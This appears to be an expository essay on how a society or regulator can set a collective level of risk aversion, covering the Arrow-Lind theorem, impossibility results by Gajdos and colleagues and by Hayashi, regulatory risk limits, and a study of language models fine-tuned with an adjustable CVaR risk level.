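Suppose a project's return has a standard deviation of $1 million and everyone has β = 0.001 per dollar. Spread over a million taxpayers, the risk costs them about $500 in total, and over 10 million it costs about $50. *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes Arrow and Lind's conclusion that governments should ignore uncertainty when they evaluate public investments whose risks the public bears.

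Sharing a risk widely can remove most of the cost that risk aversion adds to the average loss. In an example from the OECD, people normally consume 100 units, but a flood with a 20% probability would reduce that to 10. The average loss is 18 units, but people with a relative risk aversion of 1.2 would give up 42.5 to remove the danger. If taxpayers across a large country compensated every victim, and floods in different places were independent, the cost would be close to 18.

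Foldes and Rees argue in *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* that the theorem's conditions rarely hold. A public project's returns must be independent of people's other income, and each person's share must become negligible as the population grows. A project whose effects fall on a small group violates the second condition unless the government taxes all the gains and compensates all the losses. The OECD adds Baumstark and Gollier's objection that public and private investments tend to do well or badly at the same time.

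### Deaths cannot be shared out

A thousand taxpayers can each lose a thousandth of $1 million, but they can't each suffer a thousandth of a death. A government can spread the *chance* of dying more evenly, as when two workers draw lots for a dangerous job, but whoever dies still loses everything. The bereaved can receive money, and the dead can't. Arrow and Lind's argument may therefore justify risk neutrality about an ambulance service's costs, but not about its deaths. (A separate attitude to each creates the problem from the robot nurse example, where an objective can choose a plan that is worse in every outcome.)

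Adding up tolerances fails for another reason. If someone cares only about whether they survive, their utility function over their own life has just two values. Two values have no curvature, so the person's choices about their own survival can't reveal a β per life. Researchers could only survey people about how cautious the service should be about *other* people's deaths. The answers would be moral opinions about public policy, and Wilson's theorem doesn't justify adding those together.

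Averaging them is no simpler, because the result depends on whether we average β or risk tolerance, which is 1/β. Suppose two officials favour β = 0.1 and β = 1. Averaging the β values gives 0.55, which sends the team to Accident 1. Averaging their risk tolerances of 10 lives and one life gives 5.5 lives, or β = 0.18, which sends the team to Accident 2. With a larger group, the median avoids this problem because the same person is the median on either scale. The median person is also on the majority's side whenever people above some β prefer one option and people below it prefer the other, but using the median does nothing to protect a minority.

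### What society has to give up

Two theorems show that the difficulty goes beyond choosing which average to use. *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, 2007) considers people who don't know the exact probabilities. Some of them judge an option by its worst expected result over a set of possible probabilities. Maximising CVaR is one such rule, because CVaR is the expected result when an imaginary adversary picks the worst probabilities within a fixed limit.

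Their central example, restated here in terms of lives, involves two people with opposite interests. Two patients need the only dose of a medicine, and a draw with unknown odds will decide who gets it. Each patient values the draw at zero because, in the worst case, they are certain to lose. Both would rather have a treatment that gives each of them a known 1% chance of survival. But a planner who applies the same worst-case rule to the number of survivors prefers the draw, because one patient survives whoever wins.

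Gajdos and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Suppose people's interests differ enough, society follows every unanimous preference, and both society and individuals meet some mild consistency conditions. Then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual values, and either one person has all the weight and decides everything, or everyone with any weight must be neutral about uncertainty. The result holds even if everyone is equally cautious, so a county can't avoid it by finding residents who agree on α.

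One solution is to add up each person's cautious valuation, as Mogensen's planner did, and let society drop one of the consistency conditions, but then society can no longer rely on dominance. Gajdos and colleagues also mention ranking each option by its value to the person who values it least. This respects unanimity, but it isn't clear what other principles it satisfies.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, requires society to follow unanimous preferences and to become more cautious if every individual does. He finds that these two requirements make society copy one person's attitude to risk, even when everyone knows the probabilities and maximises expected utility. Which person it copies can change only if someone's ranking of riskless outcomes changes.

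By Harsanyi's theorem, society must maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose a society of two risk-neutral people must choose between a certain outcome, in which one person gets 9 units and the other gets nothing, and a gamble with an even chance of giving them 4 units each or 3 units each. With equal weights, society prefers the certain outcome, because its total is 9 and the gamble's average total is 7. If both people become cautious and their utilities become square roots, the certain outcome scores 3, while the gamble scores at least 3.46 whichever way it turns out. Society now chooses the gamble, even though both people are more cautious, because the utility curves that express their caution also make society averse to inequality.

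Hayashi sees two ways to avoid copying one person's attitude to risk. Society can let risk attitudes affect choices that involve no risk, or it can stop treating those attitudes as tastes it must respect, which means giving up the Pareto principle.

Risk-prioritarianism takes the first route by giving each person's welfare a weight that depends on both their attitude to risk and how well off they are. On one version, if two people are equally badly off and a planner can help only one, the planner should help the more cautious person. If both are equally well off, the planner should help the bolder one. A defender can point out that both people would have agreed to this policy beforehand, since it gives the cautious person more security and the bold person a better chance of doing very well. But two equally injured patients could then have different claims to an ambulance because of their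 personalities, even when nothing about the rescue is uncertain, and few emergency services could defend that to the public.

Hayashi's conflict disappears if each person cares only about survival, because caution then has no curvature to change. A society that wants a positive β for deaths must then justify it as a judgement about large disasters, even though that judgement may sometimes overrule everyone, as in the evacuation.

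### Numbers that officials have chosen

Public bodies have set similar numbers without solving these problems. The Basel Committee, which writes international standards for banks, replaced value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its revised rules on trading risk. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, so this is α = 0.025. The committee justified the new level by saying it would give roughly the same protection as the old one. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, and value-at-risk at 99% is 2.33.

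That is a sensible way to update a rule, but it doesn't measure how cautious the public is. The rule also sets how much capital a bank must hold, and doesn't require the bank to maximise CVaR. A rescue centre that used the number in its objective would give up one sure rescue for a chance of saving three only if that chance was above 98.3%.

Safety regulators have set limits on how often accidents may kill many people at once. For decades, Dutch planners used a guide value for hazardous sites under which accidents with ten or more deaths should happen less than once in 100,000 years, and those with 100 or more less than once in 10 million years. Accidents with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times as rare, which built in a strong aversion to catastrophes. Rheinberger found that agencies often assume without evidence that the public shares this aversion, which is a reason to doubt the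 100-fold requirement.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above once in 5,000 years. It based the figure on the risks society had been prepared to tolerate around the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. The Dutch guide value for 50 deaths was once in 2.5 million years, 500 times as strict. The two numbers had different legal roles, and British operators also had to reduce risks further below the limit where reasonably practicable. Neither number can be used to set α or β for a dispatcher, because a limit on how often disasters may happen doesn't determine how many everyday deaths are worth accepting to prevent a disaster.

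AI developers have also put attitudes to risk in writing, but without numbers. In guidance that became public in late 2025, Anthropic told its Claude models to accept a worse expected outcome in return for lower variance, especially in new or unclear situations. This is reasonable advice for an assistant that might delete someone's files, but without a number, a regulator couldn't test whether a model was following it to the right degree. Variance is also a poor thing to minimize literally. A plan that saves one person for certain has no variance, and adding an even chance of saving two more people raises the variance to 1. An agent that dislikes variance enough would reject the better plan, whereas an agent maximizing exponential utility never would.

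### A setting with limits

If no single number is well enough justified, a regulator could set a range and let users choose within it. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (September 2026) shows how one language model can offer such a range. During training, the model receives a randomly chosen α with each prompt and is rewarded according to the CVaR at that level. A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. All values of α share the same parameters, and the network and adjustments add about 1% to the model's size.

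The main tests used a 70-million-parameter model, trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between. The table shows CVaR scores (higher is better) on a task that penalises harmful answers.

| Model | Tested at α = 0.2 | Tested at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
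| Trained separately for each tested level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model almost matched models trained separately for each level, and stating the risk level in words had far less effect. But the model trained only at α = 0.1 did nearly as well at both levels, and the differences are well within the variation between training runs. On this task, caution therefore barely lowered the score, and a user would have little reason to choose a higher α. On the task of completing film reviews positively, the gap at α = 0.8 was larger. The adjustable model scored 0.90 and the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.79, although those scores varied much more between runs. The scores came from automated judges, with no human evaluation.

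The α here also applies to the score of the model's text. A dispatcher would need a setting that applies to lives. Methods that learn a policy for every α could provide one for small problems. The theoretical guarantee for the adjustable language model covers only levels within the training range, so software should reject any setting outside it.

A regulator choosing that range for the ambulance service could begin with the decisions each α leads to. If the objective covers a year's 100 independent rescues, every α from 0.1 to 1 favours gambling each time, so a wide range does no harm. When the reserve is judged by itself, the decision changes at α = 2/3, so a range from 0.5 to 0.9 would let whoever controls the setting decide whether the county has spare crews in a disaster. A regulator that wants an elected authority to make that decision should either keep the whole range on one side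 of 2/3 or take the reserve out of the software's control.
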